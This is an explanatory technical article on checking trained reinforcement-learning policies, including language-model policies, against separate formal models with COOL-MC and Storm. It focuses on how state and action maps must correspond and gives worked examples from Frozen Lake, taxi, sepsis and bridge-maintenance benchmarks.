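# Checking a trained policy against a separate formal model: how the states of the training environment and the verification model must correspond

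## What are the two models, and what does it mean to verify a policy?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward over time. Training produces a policy, a rule that maps what the agent observes to an action. The policy is often a neural network, and looking at the network's weights rarely reveals what it will do in situations that did not come up in training.

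In model checking, an engineer writes a mathematical model of a system, states a requirement in a formal logic, and has a program work out whether the model meets the requirement. Probabilistic model checking extends this to systems that involve chance. The answer can then be a number, such as the probability that a taxi ever runs out of fuel on the road.

Researchers who want guarantees about a trained policy combine the two techniques. They train the policy in simulation code, the training environment, and then check it on a formal model of the same situation, the verification model. People often write the two separately, in different languages and for different purposes. The checker works only on the verification model, so its result applies to the training environment only to the extent that their states, actions and behaviour correspond.

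### The training environment

Most research code connects the agent to its environment through a small programming interface that OpenAI released in 2016 as OpenAI Gym. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes its maintained successor. The interface has two main methods. Calling `reset` puts the simulation into an initial state and returns the first observation. Calling `step` with an action moves the simulation forward by one time step and returns a new observation, a reward, and a signal for whether the episode is over. The environment also declares which observations and actions are valid.

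An episode can terminate because of the state, for example when the taxi runs out of fuel or the robot reaches its goal. It can also be truncated, which means it could have continued but reached a step limit that applies regardless of the state. Gymnasium applies such a limit by default.

The `reset` method draws a state from a distribution over initial states. Given an action a in state s, `step` draws the next state s′ from a distribution T(s, a) and returns an observation of s′ and the reward. The interface has no method that returns T(s, a), and the code behind it may not contain that distribution explicitly. A physics engine or a few calls to a random number generator can produce the next state without listing the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Gymnasium's alternative functional interface has a separate transition function, but that function also computes a single next state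 and does not list the distribution.

The simulation can only return to the start with `reset` or move forward with `step`. Anyone who wants to know how often action a leads from state s to state s′ therefore has to run the simulation until it reaches s, take a, record the outcome, and repeat this many times. These samples are enough for learning, since the common training algorithms need nothing else.

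### The verification model

A probabilistic model checker needs the distribution, and the usual way to supply it is a Markov decision process (MDP). *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) defines an MDP as a tuple (S, s₀, Act, Tr, rew, AP, L). S is a finite set of states, s₀ is the initial state, and Act is a finite set of actions. Tr maps a state and an action to a probability distribution over next states. If Tr is undefined for a pair, that action is unavailable in that state. The reward function rew is used in training but not in checking a probability. AP is a set of atomic propositions, which are basic statements such as "collision", and L determines which of them hold in each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

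Listing every state by hand would be hopeless for most systems, so engineers write MDPs in a modelling language. The model checker Storm accepts several, among them PRISM and the exchange format JANI. A PRISM model consists of modules with variables, each with a type and usually a finite range, and a state is one assignment of values to all the variables. The dynamics take the form of guarded commands, such as this one:

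`[a0] s=0 -> 0.7:(s'=1) + 0.3:(s'=2);`

The guard `s=0` makes action a0 available when s is 0. The rest of the command sets s to 1 with probability 0.7 and to 2 with probability 0.3. A label names a condition, so `label "survival" = s=2;` marks state 2 as survival.

The command comes from a four-state model that Gross uses to illustrate the notation before turning to ICU-Sepsis, a much larger benchmark built from hospital records. The small model has these transitions:

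| State | Action | Next states and probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | a0 | state 1: 0.7; state 2: 0.3 |
| 0 (start) | a1 | state 1: 0.4; state 3: 0.6 |
| 1 | a0 | state 2: 0.8; state 3: 0.2 |
| 2 (survival) | end | state 2: 1 |
| 3 (death) | end | state 3: 1 |

Users state requirements in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). A PCTL property has the form P~p(ψ), where ψ describes a set of paths through the model, p is a threshold, and ~ is one of <, ≤, ≥ and >. The simplest and most common properties concern reachability. The path formula ◇φ, read "eventually φ", holds on a path that reaches a state satisfying φ after any number of steps. So P≥0.8(◇ survival) requires that the patient eventually survives with probability at least 0.8. The bounded version, ◇≤200 φ, allows at most 200 steps. The until formula φ₁ U φ₂ holds on a path that reaches a state satisfying φ₂ and satisfies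 φ₁ at every state before that, so it suits requirements such as "reach the goal without a collision on the way". Users can also omit the threshold and write P=?(ψ), and Storm then computes the probability itself.

### Building the chain that the policy induces

An MDP leaves the choice of action open. When a policy fixes one action in every state it reaches, the result is a discrete-time Markov chain, which has exactly one distribution over next states in each state. Here, verifying a policy means checking a property on this induced Markov chain.

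The policy usually does not accept a state of the verification model as it stands. It expects the kind of input it received in training, so a function 𝕆 has to turn the model's state into that input. This function is the state map; Gross's term for it is the observation function. With policy π, the transition probabilities of the induced chain are

Tr^π(s, s′) = Tr(s, π(𝕆(s)), s′).

Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *COOL-MC*, presented an open-source tool that builds this chain and passes it to Storm. The tool does not build the full MDP first and then prune it. The construction, as the sepsis paper sets it out, runs as follows:

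1. Begin with an empty chain and go to the initial state s₀.
2. If the current state is already in the chain, or has no bearing on the property, go no further from it. Otherwise add it and attach its labels.
3. Apply the state map, feed the result to the policy, and read off the action.
4. Look up that action in the verification model and copy every successor with positive probability, along with the probability, into the chain. Ignore all other actions.
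5. Repeat from step 2 for each successor until no new state turns up.
6. Give the finished chain and the PCTL property to Storm.

In the four-state model, take a policy that picks a0 in state 0. The construction adds state 0 and copies its transitions to states 1 and 2. It never looks at a1. State 1 leads to states 2 and 3, which loop on themselves, and the chain is complete. Storm then solves one equation per state. Write x(s) for the probability of eventually surviving from state s. Survival has already happened in state 2, so x(2) = 1, and it can no longer happen in state 3, so x(3) = 0. From state 1 the value is x(1) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. For the initial state this gives

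x(0) = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.86.

A policy that picks a1 in state 0 induces a different chain, with x(0) = 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.32. The requirement P≥0.8(◇ survival) holds for a0 and fails for a1. Since only state 0 offers a choice, the values for a0 and a1 are also the highest and lowest that any policy can reach. Storm can compute such bounds on a full MDP without a trained policy, but a particular network's value may fall anywhere between them.

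Every probability in the induced chain comes from the verification model. The policy only chooses actions, and the training environment is not used to build the chain. The neural network is a black box that returns an action for an input, which is why Gross and colleagues can describe their tool as independent of the network's architecture.

The policy must be memoryless, meaning that its action depends only on the current input. The construction queries the policy once per state and records one action, so it cannot represent a policy that acts differently when it returns to a state. *COOL-MC* (2026), a case study on maintaining a network of bridges, lists this as a limitation, along with the need for discrete states and actions. Users can work around the memoryless requirement by adding the relevant history to the state, but this makes the model larger.

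A network may also output an action that is unavailable in the current state. In the four-state model, this would happen if it returned a1 in state 1. According to *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026), COOL-MC then substitutes the first available action in alphabetical order, here a0. The verified result then describes the network combined with this substitution rule.

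### Why not simply run more episodes?

A developer could run the trained policy in the simulator a few thousand times and count the failures. This takes little compute, needs no second model, and tests the policy in the same program in which it learned. It works fairly well for events of moderate probability. If the true survival probability is 0.86, a thousand independent episodes will usually give an estimate within about two percentage points. A related technique, statistical model checking, attaches error bounds to such estimates.

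Rare events are harder to measure by testing. Suppose a policy causes a crash in one episode out of 100,000. A test of 10,000 episodes will then have no crashes about nine times in ten, and that result shows only that the crash rate is probably below three in 10,000. A model checker avoids this problem because it adds up the probabilities of all paths that lead to a crash, including the very unlikely ones.

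Time limits are another weakness of sampling. "Eventually" in PCTL has no deadline, but a test episode stops at its step limit and may miss a failure that tends to occur late.

How often a policy chooses the optimal action can be a poor guide to whether it meets a requirement. In the weight-space paper, a language model wrote the weights of small policy networks directly, and Storm checked them. In one task, a taxi had to finish two jobs and, until then, never carry a passenger with less than 4 units of fuel. One network chose an optimal action in 98.4% of the states but met the requirement with probability 0. On a version of the task without the fuel rule, two networks chose optimally in only 39% of the states but still reached the best possible probability, because their mistakes were in states that did not affect the outcome. A single test episode that checked the fuel rule would also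 have exposed the failing network, so the example is evidence against scoring a policy action by action more than against simulation.

By default, Storm computes probabilities to a precision of 10⁻⁶, so they are not strictly exact, though papers on the subject often call them that. Different solution methods also give slightly different answers. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) reports winning probabilities between 0.6313573 and 0.6313577 from three methods run on a model of a children's board game. Loosening the precision to 0.1 moved the result to 0.58. At the default setting, the numerical error is negligible for most purposes. But the precision setting doesn't correct errors in the model. If the 0.7 in a PRISM command is a poor estimate, Storm's result will still depend on that estimate, however precisely it is computed.

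### Why the chain can fit where the MDP does not

The number of states in a model grows as the product of the number of values each variable can take. *COOL-MC* (2026), a case study on ordering blood platelets for a regional blood bank, uses eight variables: the day of the week, stock in five age classes, the pending order, and a marker for the phase of the day. These variables have about 12.4 billion combinations of values. Many of these combinations can never occur, and a model built by starting from the initial state and following one policy does not have to include them.

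Gross and colleagues measured the effect on several benchmarks, using a laptop with 8 GB of memory. In the taxi benchmark, an agent carries passengers and has to manage its fuel. In collision avoidance, an agent moves on a grid with two moving obstacles. On each move, it stays where it is with a probability called slickness, here 0.1.

| Benchmark | States, full MDP | Transitions, full MDP | States, induced chain | Transitions, induced chain |
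|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 8,576 | 39,608 | 252 | 507 |
| Collision avoidance, 10×10 | 1,077,628 | 118,595,768 | 1,000,000 | 29,256,683 |
| Collision avoidance, 11×11 | 1,885,813 | 211,956,692 | 1,771,561 | 52,433,826 |
| Collision avoidance, 12×12 | 3,148,444 | 359,797,152 | 2,985,984 | 89,198,366 |

Storm ran out of memory on the full 10×10 model. The induced chain fitted in memory, and COOL-MC took 3,106 seconds to build it and Storm another 226 seconds to check it. At 12×12, COOL-MC built the chain in 6,619 seconds, but the check failed.

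The reductions have different causes in the two benchmarks. The taxi policy keeps to a small part of the state space, so the chain has about 3% of the original states. In collision avoidance the number of states hardly falls. One million is 100 cubed, the number of ways to place an agent and two obstacles on 100 cells, and the counts for the larger grids are 121 cubed and 144 cubed, so the policy rules out almost no arrangement. The number of transitions falls to roughly a quarter, as one would expect when a policy keeps one of four directions in each state. The bridge study has up to 63 joint maintenance actions per state, so fixing the policy should remove a far larger share of its transitions.

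In the 10×10 case, Storm calculated that the expected number of steps until a collision was 470.73. The appendix of the 2022 paper lists much smaller grid limits and a slickness of 0 as the training constants, so this figure seems to describe the policy on a larger and more slippery grid than the one it was trained on.

### Why there are two models in the first place

Training requires many samples, so simulators need to be fast. The policy in the platelet study trained for 25,000 episodes of up to 200 steps each, or up to five million steps, even though the problem is small. Gymnasium lets users run a batch of identical environments side by side to speed up sampling, and simple environments run even faster when written with array operations. Simulators can also use anything the programming language allows, including physics engines and continuous positions and velocities.

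A model for analysis needs a finite state space small enough to store and a stated probability for every outcome of every action. In the platelet model, for example, daily demand follows a Poisson distribution, which has no upper limit. A simulator could draw a number from it directly, but the PRISM version cuts the distribution off at 20 units and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one. It also counts stock in units of four platelet pools, which keeps the ranges small, and splits each day into an ordering phase and a demand phase, so that the controller's choices and the random outcomes occur in separate steps. These decisions make sense for a model checker, but someone writing a simulator for the same blood bank would have had little reason to make them.

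In many projects the simulator also exists before the formal model. Frozen Lake, a standard gym benchmark, is an example. An agent crosses a slippery 4×4 grid to fetch a Frisbee without falling into the water, and its moves go in the intended direction only a third of the time. Gross and colleagues trained a policy for 100,000 episodes in the gym environment and then checked it on a PRISM model of the same lake. The probability of ending in the water was 0.18. If the agent otherwise reaches the Frisbee, it succeeds with probability 0.82, close to the optimum of 0.822 that the weight-space paper gives for its Frozen Lake model. During training, however, the best success rate over any 100 episodes was only 0.56. Exploration probably explains much of the gap, since the training algorithm took at least one action in ten at random and the checked policy took none. But the two numbers come from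 different programs, and differences in how those programs treat the ice or the end of an episode could explain some of the gap.

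## Why can a policy not be checked until the states are related?

The 2022 paper *COOL-MC* describes a tool that takes an environment with a gym interface, in which the user trains the policy, and an MDP in the PRISM language, on which Storm checks the policy. Gross, Jansen and their co-authors assume no formal relation between the two inputs, but they note that the states of the environment and the MDP must be related somehow for verification. They leave the user to define this relation and offer ways to abstract the policy's inputs that can help.

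A policy trained in a gym environment may be incompatible with a related formal model, often because the states, actions or rewards differ. Different rewards matter little here, because checking a probability does not use them. Different states or actions either prevent the check from starting or let it run on the wrong inputs.

### Translating states and actions

A policy may have learned from observations that are lists of numbers in a fixed order, images or single integers, while COOL-MC represents a state as an assignment of values to PRISM variables. Unless the two have the same form, passing the COOL-MC state to the policy is a type error. The policy's output has the same problem, because a network typically returns one score for each action position, while a PRISM model has named actions with guards.

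The check therefore needs an action map as well as the state map 𝕆. The action map, written α here, turns the policy's output into an action of the verification model. It also needs the current state, because an action may be available in one state and not in another. For a policy π, the rule that Storm evaluates is

σ(s) = α(s, π(𝕆(s))),

and the induced chain moves from s to s′ with probability Tr(s, σ(s), s′). The verified result is about σ, the combination of state map, policy and action map. If σ violates a requirement, the fault may lie in any of the three parts. If it meets the requirement, someone who later uses the same network with a different preprocessing step has a different σ and no result for it.

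In the easiest case, the user trains the policy on the PRISM model itself, and the state map just copies the variables. Even then, the user may have to leave some out. According to the documentation of *MC PIA*, a branch of the COOL-MC code, users should hide variables that exist only to make the PRISM model work. The state of the James Bond benchmark, a simplified Atari game, consists of 18 pixels and one such auxiliary variable. Users can also supply a mapping file, which COOL-MC applies to each state before it queries the policy. Neither option would help with a network trained on the original game, whose screen has 210 by 160 pixels. Someone would have to write a function that draws a plausible full screen from 18 pixels.

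Inputs of the right type can still have the wrong meaning. Suppose a taxi policy was trained with the fuel level scaled to between 0 and 1, while the PRISM model stores it as a whole number from 0 to 10. A state map that copies the variable passes 3 where training would have passed 0.3. The network accepts this input, but the policy may well skip refueling, because a full tank was 1 in training. COOL-MC still builds the chain and Storm still returns a probability, without any error message.

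A mistake in the action map can also go unnoticed. In the four-state sepsis example from the previous section, a network that chooses a0 in both state 0 and state 1 has a survival probability of 0.86. If the action map swaps the two actions, the chain in state 0 gets the transitions of a1, which lead to state 1 with probability 0.4 and to death with probability 0.6. In state 1, a1 is unavailable, so COOL-MC substitutes the first available action, a0. This is the action the network chose, so the substitution hides the mistake in that state. The computed survival probability is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, even though nothing is wrong with the network.

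### Running the policy is not enough

With both maps in place, the policy can run on the verification model. But a developer usually wants a result that applies to the training environment, and the maps cannot guarantee this because neither involves that environment's dynamics. If the developer replaced every probability in the PRISM model and kept both maps, the check would still run. It would give a different answer, and the developer could not tell from the maps which answer applied to the training environment.

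Checking the policy also requires a state correspondence, which relates states of the two models that represent the same situation. The policy has to receive the same input in corresponding states, and the same action has to lead from them to corresponding states with equal or at least similar probabilities.

COOL-MC leaves it to its users to relate the states. *MC PIA* recommends training in the PRISM environment or, if there is one, in the "matching" gym environment, but does not define "matching". The verification command takes a stored policy, a PRISM file, values for the model's constants and a property. The name of the gym environment is an argument for training only, so the tool does not compare that environment with the PRISM model. The 2022 paper likewise describes guarantees as specifications that hold on a formal model, which an expert has to write.

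An experiment in the weight-space paper, designed to test generalization, also shows how different the two requirements can be. Gross checked six networks, which language models had written for a taxi with two jobs, on a model with three jobs. Both models have the same ten variables and the same six actions, so the maps are identical and correct. All six networks complete two jobs with probability 1. Four of them also complete three jobs with probability 1, and the other two complete all three with probability 0.

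The models behave identically until the second job is done. The two-job episode then ends, but the three-job taxi has to keep working, and the two networks fail in exactly the states that follow. If the two-job model had been the verification model and the three-job version the training environment, the check would have given a perfect score to a policy that never completes the third job.

One way to avoid the translation is to check the policy in the simulator. *PyDSMC*, by Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues, presents a tool that runs a trained policy in any environment with the Gymnasium interface and computes confidence intervals for quantities such as the probability of reaching a goal. It needs no state map, because the policy receives the observations it was trained on. Gros and colleagues note that COOL-MC and the similar tool MoGym let gym software use formal models, but not the reverse.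 With those tools, a user who has only a simulator, as with most physics and Atari benchmarks, would first have to write a formal model. PyDSMC removes that step, but it still estimates its results from sampled episodes, which makes them less reliable for rare events.

### A model with less detail than the policy needs: sepsis treatment

The state map is harder to construct when a verification state contains less information than the policy needs. In *ICU-Sepsis*, Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) built a benchmark from the records of about 17,000 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They divided each hospital stay into four-hour blocks, described the patient in each block by 47 features, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory values, and grouped similar descriptions into clusters, each of which became a state. Each of the 25 actions combines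 one of five dose levels of intravenous fluid with one of five dose levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

The benchmark identifies each state by an integer. An optional table gives the centroid of each cluster, which is the average of its members' features on a normalised scale. A policy that stores one action per state needs only the integer. Gross trained a neural network that takes all 47 features, so his state map looks up the integer in the centroid table and passes the centroid to the network. He did not put the features into the PRISM model because doing so made the files grow to several gigabytes, and the model checkers ran out of memory before they could load them.

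Gross reports 717 states, which are the benchmark's 716 plus an artificial initial state from which patients enter the clusters in the proportions seen at admission. He describes all 716 as clinical conditions, but according to Choudhary and colleagues, three of these only model survival, death and the end of the episode. The state set printed in Gross's paper has 718 elements, which looks like a mistake, since COOL-MC also reached 717 states when it built the chain for the trained policy.

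The centroid table affects some of the results and not others:

| Query | Probability | Where the state map matters |
|---|---|---|
| Survival, best possible policy | 0.8751 | nowhere |
| Survival, worst possible policy | 0.633 | nowhere |
| Survival, trained policy | 0.8751 | in the choice of actions |
| Survival with no treatment at any point, trained policy | 0.2159 | in the choice of actions |
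| Survival without ever entering a `high_sofa` state, best possible policy | 0.4667 | in the labels |
| Ever entering a `high_sofa` state, lowest value for any policy | 0.4428 | in the labels |

Storm computes the best and worst survival probabilities from the full MDP, using the integers and no network. The best probability, 0.8751, also provides a check on the PRISM model, because it rounds to the optimal value of 0.88 that Choudhary and colleagues computed directly from their tables.

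The trained network's figure of 0.8751 depends on the map. The network accepts any combination of 47 numbers, but the check used its output for at most 717 combinations. The network may recommend different doses for patients in the same cluster, because they are similar but not identical. The chain includes only the dose recommended at the centroid. Gross found that in 93.4% of the states, the most important feature for the network's choice was the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours. Two patients in one cluster who had received different amounts could therefore get different recommendations.

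A centroid may not resemble any possible patient. For example, one feature records whether the patient is on a ventilator. If six in ten members of a cluster are on one, the average is 0.6, but an actual patient's value can only be 0 or 1. The network also learned from these averages, so its behaviour on an actual patient's values is untested.

Gross suggests that a network that takes clinical features as input might generalise to patients outside the model, which a list of actions for integer states cannot do. That may be true, but the verified probability is not evidence for it, because a lookup table with the same 717 actions would induce the same chain and get the same probability, 0.8751.

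Some labels also depend on the map. COOL-MC labels a state `high_sofa` if its centroid's SOFA value, a score for organ failure, is in the top quarter. Some patients in a cluster without this label may have scores above the threshold, and some in a cluster with it may have scores below. The 0.4428 in the table is therefore the lowest achievable probability of entering a cluster whose average score is high. The probability that an individual patient's score ever becomes high could be larger or smaller. The labels for survival and death don't have this problem because they are attached directly to particular integers.

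The benchmark also translates actions. Choudhary and colleagues estimated outcomes only for treatments that doctors had given about 20 times or more in a state, and assigned every other dose the average outcome of those common treatments. A network that recommends a dose nobody would give is therefore treated as if it had picked one of the common treatments at random. This explains why a policy that picks doses at random reaches 0.78, the same as the estimated policy of the clinicians. It also means that the lower bound of 0.633 is the worst result that common treatments can produce when combined as badly as possible. A real patient could fare much worse under a reckless policy.

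σ may also include a shield, a safety layer that replaces an agent's unsafe actions. During training, Gross used a shield that replaced every suboptimal action with an optimal one. If it had stayed on during verification, any network would have scored 0.8751. The shield seems to have been off, because removing single features from the network lowered the survival probability, which could not have happened with the shield on.

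In this case, Gross trained the network on the same MDP used for verification, with the same centroids, so the verified probability should hold in the training environment too. The larger gap is between that environment and a hospital, and Gross and Choudhary et al. both warn against drawing medical conclusions from the benchmark. Clustering can also make the next state depend on more than the current state, as discussed later in connection with abstracting the environment.

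### A policy that receives only part of the state: language models

The opposite mismatch occurs when the verification model's states contain more information than the policy is given. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) uses language models as policies and checks them with an extension of COOL-MC. A language model takes text and returns text, so states and actions clearly need to be translated. The state map writes a prompt containing a description of the task and the values of some variables. The action map parses the reply for an action. If it finds no valid one, it uses a default action or raises an error.

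A state map can leave out much of the state, as the taxi prompt does. The state includes the taxi's position, its fuel, the passenger's location and destination, whether the passenger is on board, and how many jobs are done. Of these, the prompt includes only the taxi's coordinates and fuel level. It also includes an instruction to avoid running out of fuel, the location of the gas station, and four moves, but not the actions for picking up and dropping off passengers. The language model must therefore give the same answer in any two states with the same position and fuel. This is a reasonable choice for checking whether the tank ever runs empty, since a driver needs little else to find the gas station in time. The same composite would be no use for checking whether the taxi completes its jobs.

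Gross and colleagues tested five small open models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on three tasks. The table gives the probability of failure on each task, with a policy trained by reinforcement learning for comparison.

| Policy | Taxi: runs out of fuel | Frozen Lake: falls into the water | Stock Market: goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | no result after 5 hours |
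| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

The language models mostly did worse than the trained policies, but the sizes of the induced chains show that some of the numbers need careful interpretation. In the three taxi runs that failed, the chain has 11 states with one successor each. A tank holds ten units and each move uses one, so this is consistent with a taxi that drives from full to empty without refuelling. The reinforcement learning policy's chain has 252 states because that taxi also carries passengers, so the two kinds of policy were not doing the same job.

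Mistral's perfect score on Frozen Lake comes from a chain with 4 states and 10 transitions. The Frisbee is at least six moves from the start, so a chain that small cannot include it. A model that answers "up" in every cell of the top row would produce these counts, because the agent would only bump against the edge or slip sideways, never falling into a hole. A second query, for the probability of reaching the Frisbee, would have returned 0.

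DeepSeek-R1's success with the taxi may depend partly on the action map. Its chain has 6 states, and the model produced 2 invalid actions while COOL-MC built it. If the parser replaced those with a default action, up to a third of the decisions in the verified policy came from the parser. With a different default, the taxi might have taken another route and run out of fuel. The result of zero is correct for this combination of prompt, model and parser, but a new parser or a reworded prompt would require another check. Gross and colleagues similarly say that the models underperform "under the current state encoder".

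The construction also needs the policy to give the same reply whenever it gets the same prompt. Language models normally choose their words with some randomness, so Gross and colleagues fixed the random seeds, and their result describes the model with those seeds. A deployed system that samples freely could choose different actions in the same state, so recording one action per state would not be enough. The tool also has to query the model once for every state, which limits its speed. DeepSeek-R1 writes out long reasoning before it answers, and its 17-state Frozen Lake chain took more than four hours.

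*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for specifying and enforcing safe behaviour, found no study in its collection that applies PRISM-style PCTL model checking to the plans of language-model agents. The survey proposes learning a Markov chain from records of what an agent did and checking that chain. This would avoid writing a formal model by hand, but someone would still have to decide which moments in different records count as the same state.

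The weak results from 2025 also no longer reflect what language models can do on these tasks. In the weight-space paper, Gross gave two much newer models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, versions of the same three tasks, and all 18 runs produced a policy with the best possible probability of success. The set-up was easier in some ways, since the models received the full PRISM code as well as a short description, and wrote the weights of a small network instead of choosing each action in turn. Their prompt also included the variable for each network input, the action for each output, and what COOL-MC does when an action is unavailable, so they could design the network around the state map and the action map. The finished network is fixed, so checking it gives the same result each time, even though the language model might write a different network if asked again.

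## Which assumptions fail when the two models do not match?

A state map and an action map can both run without error and still rest on unstated assumptions. *COOL-MC*, the platelet case study, states two assumptions explicitly, that the policy sees every variable exactly as the model stores it and that every action is available in every state. Others usually go unstated, such as that both models start in the same state or that a step covers the same amount of time in each. When an assumption fails, the check may stop with an error or produce a plausible but wrong number.

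| Assumption | A violation that usually raises an error | A violation that returns a number |
|---|---|---|
| Order, units and scaling of features | The network expects seven inputs and gets six | Two whole-number features change places |
| Action numbering and availability | The network returns a number that has no action name | The two models number the actions differently |
| Initial state | The command leaves the start position undefined | The start position has a different value |
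| Transition probabilities | The probabilities in a command add up to 0.9967 | They add up to 1 but differ from the simulator's |
| End of episode | A policy stored as a table has no row for the model's extra end state | The simulator stops after 100 steps and the property has no deadline |
| Hidden variables | The network needs an input that the model lacks | The state map fills the gap with a constant |
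| History | The network needs four frames and gets one | The state map repeats the current frame four times |
| Labels | The property names a label that does not exist | The label exists but marks a different event |

### Frozen Lake by hand

Frozen Lake is small enough to solve by hand, so we can calculate the effects of several of these mistakes exactly. Farama Foundation's *Frozen Lake*, the benchmark's page in the Gymnasium documentation, gives the layout and rules. The agent starts in cell 0, the Frisbee is in cell 15, and cells 5, 7, 11 and 12 are holes. A move goes in the chosen direction or in either of the two sideways directions, each with probability 1/3. A move off the edge leaves the agent where it is.

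Take the following policy:

| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | 0: left | 1: up | 2: up | 3: up |
| Row 1 | 4: left | 5: hole | 6: left | 7: hole |
| Row 2 | 8: up | 9: down | 10: left | 11: hole |
| Row 3 | 12: hole | 13: right | 14: down | 15: Frisbee |

The policy often pushes against a wall or away from the goal, which makes sense because the agent can slip sideways on the ice. In cell 4, for example, "left" is the only action that cannot send the agent right, into the hole at 5.

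Write V with a cell number for the probability of eventually reaching the Frisbee from that cell. In cell 0, the moves left and up both hit the edge and the move down leads to cell 4, so V0 = (V0 + V0 + V4)/3, which gives V0 = V4. In cell 4 the agent stays, goes up to 0 or goes down to 8, so 3V4 = V4 + V0 + V8 and V8 = V4. The same reasoning in cell 8 gives V9 = V8. In the top row the policy always pushes up, so the agent only drifts sideways until it gets back to cell 0, and those cells have the same value too. Cells 0 to 4, 8 and 9 therefore share one value, v. The other cells give five equations:

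- 2v = V13 + V10
- 2V13 = V14 + v
- 2V14 = V13 + 1
- 3V10 = V6 + v + V14
- 3V6 = v + V10

The second and third equations give V13 = (1 + 2v)/3 and V14 = (2 + v)/3. Substituting V13 into the first gives V10 = (4v − 1)/3. The last two equations combine to give 8V10 = 5v + 2. Substituting V10 gives 32v − 8 = 15v + 6, so v = 14/17, or about 0.82. The other values are V6 = 9/17, V10 = 13/17, V13 = 15/17 and V14 = 16/17.

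This agrees with what the 2022 paper *COOL-MC* reports for its trained network: a probability of 0.18 (here 3/17) of falling into the water and 0.76 (here 13/17) of reaching the Frisbee from cell 10. The paper also notes that the network falls in only from cell 6, which is true of this policy too. The policy visits 13 cells, counting one hole and the Frisbee, and adding an end state gives the 14 states and 34 transitions in the paper's results. The paper is slightly wrong to describe the agent as safe for the rest of the way once it has moved down from cell 9. V13 is 15/17, because a slip from cell 13 can take the agent back up to 9.

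### Action numbering and availability

Gym numbers the actions 0 for left, 1 for down, 2 for right and 3 for up. The Farama Foundation's page gives this numbering for the current version, and *FrozenLake v0*, a page in the Gym project's wiki, gives it for the version that the COOL-MC documentation uses. The appendix of the 2022 paper lists the actions as up, left, down, right. The list is presented as a set, so its order has no meaning, and the agreement with the hand calculation shows that the tool translated the actions correctly. But someone writing an action map from the list could easily mistake its order for the numbering.

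With that mistake, 0 becomes up, 1 becomes left, 2 becomes down and 3 becomes right. From the start, the agent then behaves like this:

| Cell | Action the policy chose | Number | Action the model carries out | Possible next cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | left | 0 | up | 0, 1 |
| 1 | up | 3 | right | 1, 2, 5 (hole) |
| 2 | up | 3 | right | 2, 3, 6 |
| 3 | up | 3 | right | 3, 7 (hole) |
| 6 | left | 0 | up | 2, 5 (hole), 7 (hole) |

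The network is unchanged, but the agent never gets below the second row, so it reaches the Frisbee with probability 0. Every cell on the list eventually leads to a hole, so the agent falls in with probability 1, after 6.6 steps on average.

A result of exactly 0 might make a developer suspicious, but smaller mistakes give less obvious results. If the action map only swaps up and down, the same equations give 33/707, or about 0.05, which looks like the score of a badly trained network. This swap is easy to make because models use different coordinate conventions. Moving up lowers the row number in Frozen Lake but increases the y-coordinate in the taxi prompt that Gross and colleagues wrote for language models.

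A different kind of error occurs when the policy chooses an action that is unavailable in the verification model. *COOL-MC*, the bridge case study, first assumes that every action is available in every state and then describes a model in which this is false. Each year the policy chooses one of four actions for each of three bridges: nothing (cost 0), minor maintenance (1), major maintenance (2) or replacement (4). If the chosen combination costs more than the remaining budget, COOL-MC's alphabetical substitution always replaces it with `a0_0_0`, which does nothing to any bridge. A request to replace two bridges with 7 units left therefore results in a year without any maintenance, whereas an agency might replace one bridge and postpone the other.

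The substitution can also affect how one reads other results. The policy empties its budget with a probability of only about one in a million, and Gross takes this as a sign of conservative spending. That may be right, but a rule that turns overspending into no spending also keeps money in the budget, and the probability alone does not show how often the rule applied.

Choosing an unavailable action may have different consequences in training. *MC PIA* describes an optional penalty for such choices and advises modellers to make every action available in every state where they can. The stock market prompt for language models instead treats any illegal choice as "hold". If the PRISM model left out illegal actions, alphabetical substitution would turn an attempt to sell nonexistent shares into "buy" whenever the trader had enough cash.

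### Order, units and scaling of features

The bridge policy takes seven inputs: the condition of each of the three bridges, the remaining budget, the year within the four-year budget cycle, the year overall, and a flag that marks the start. All seven are small whole numbers, so the network still produces an output if they are in the wrong order. Order matters even among the three bridges. Gross measured how strongly the network's output responds to each input and got an average of 2.09 for bridge 1 and 0.88 for bridge 3. If a state map swapped these two, the network would respond more strongly to the condition of bridge 3 than to that of bridge 1.

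The direction of a rating scale also matters. The study uses the American system, in which 9 means excellent and 0 means failed, but other countries rate their bridges differently. If a state map passed on ratings unchanged from a scale where low numbers are good, the policy would probably spend money on sound bridges and neglect the failing ones.

One of Gross's experiments shows how large such an effect can be. Without changing the model itself, he changed the year that the network received so that it always appeared to be in the last four years of the 20-year plan. The probability that a bridge fails rose from 0.0355 to 0.0754. He was testing whether the policy neglects maintenance towards the end of the plan, but a state map that numbered the years from the wrong starting point would produce a similar error by accident, and a failure probability of 7.5% would look as credible as 3.5%.

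In Frozen Lake, the only feature is the cell number, which gym computes as row × 4 + column. Suppose a PRISM model numbers the cells down the columns instead, and the state map copies the number. In the cell below the start, the network receives 1 instead of 4 and outputs "up". That action can return the agent to the start, leave it in place, or move it to the right, into the hole at cell 5. The agent moves between the two cells until it falls in, after 9 steps on average, so the verified success probability is 0.

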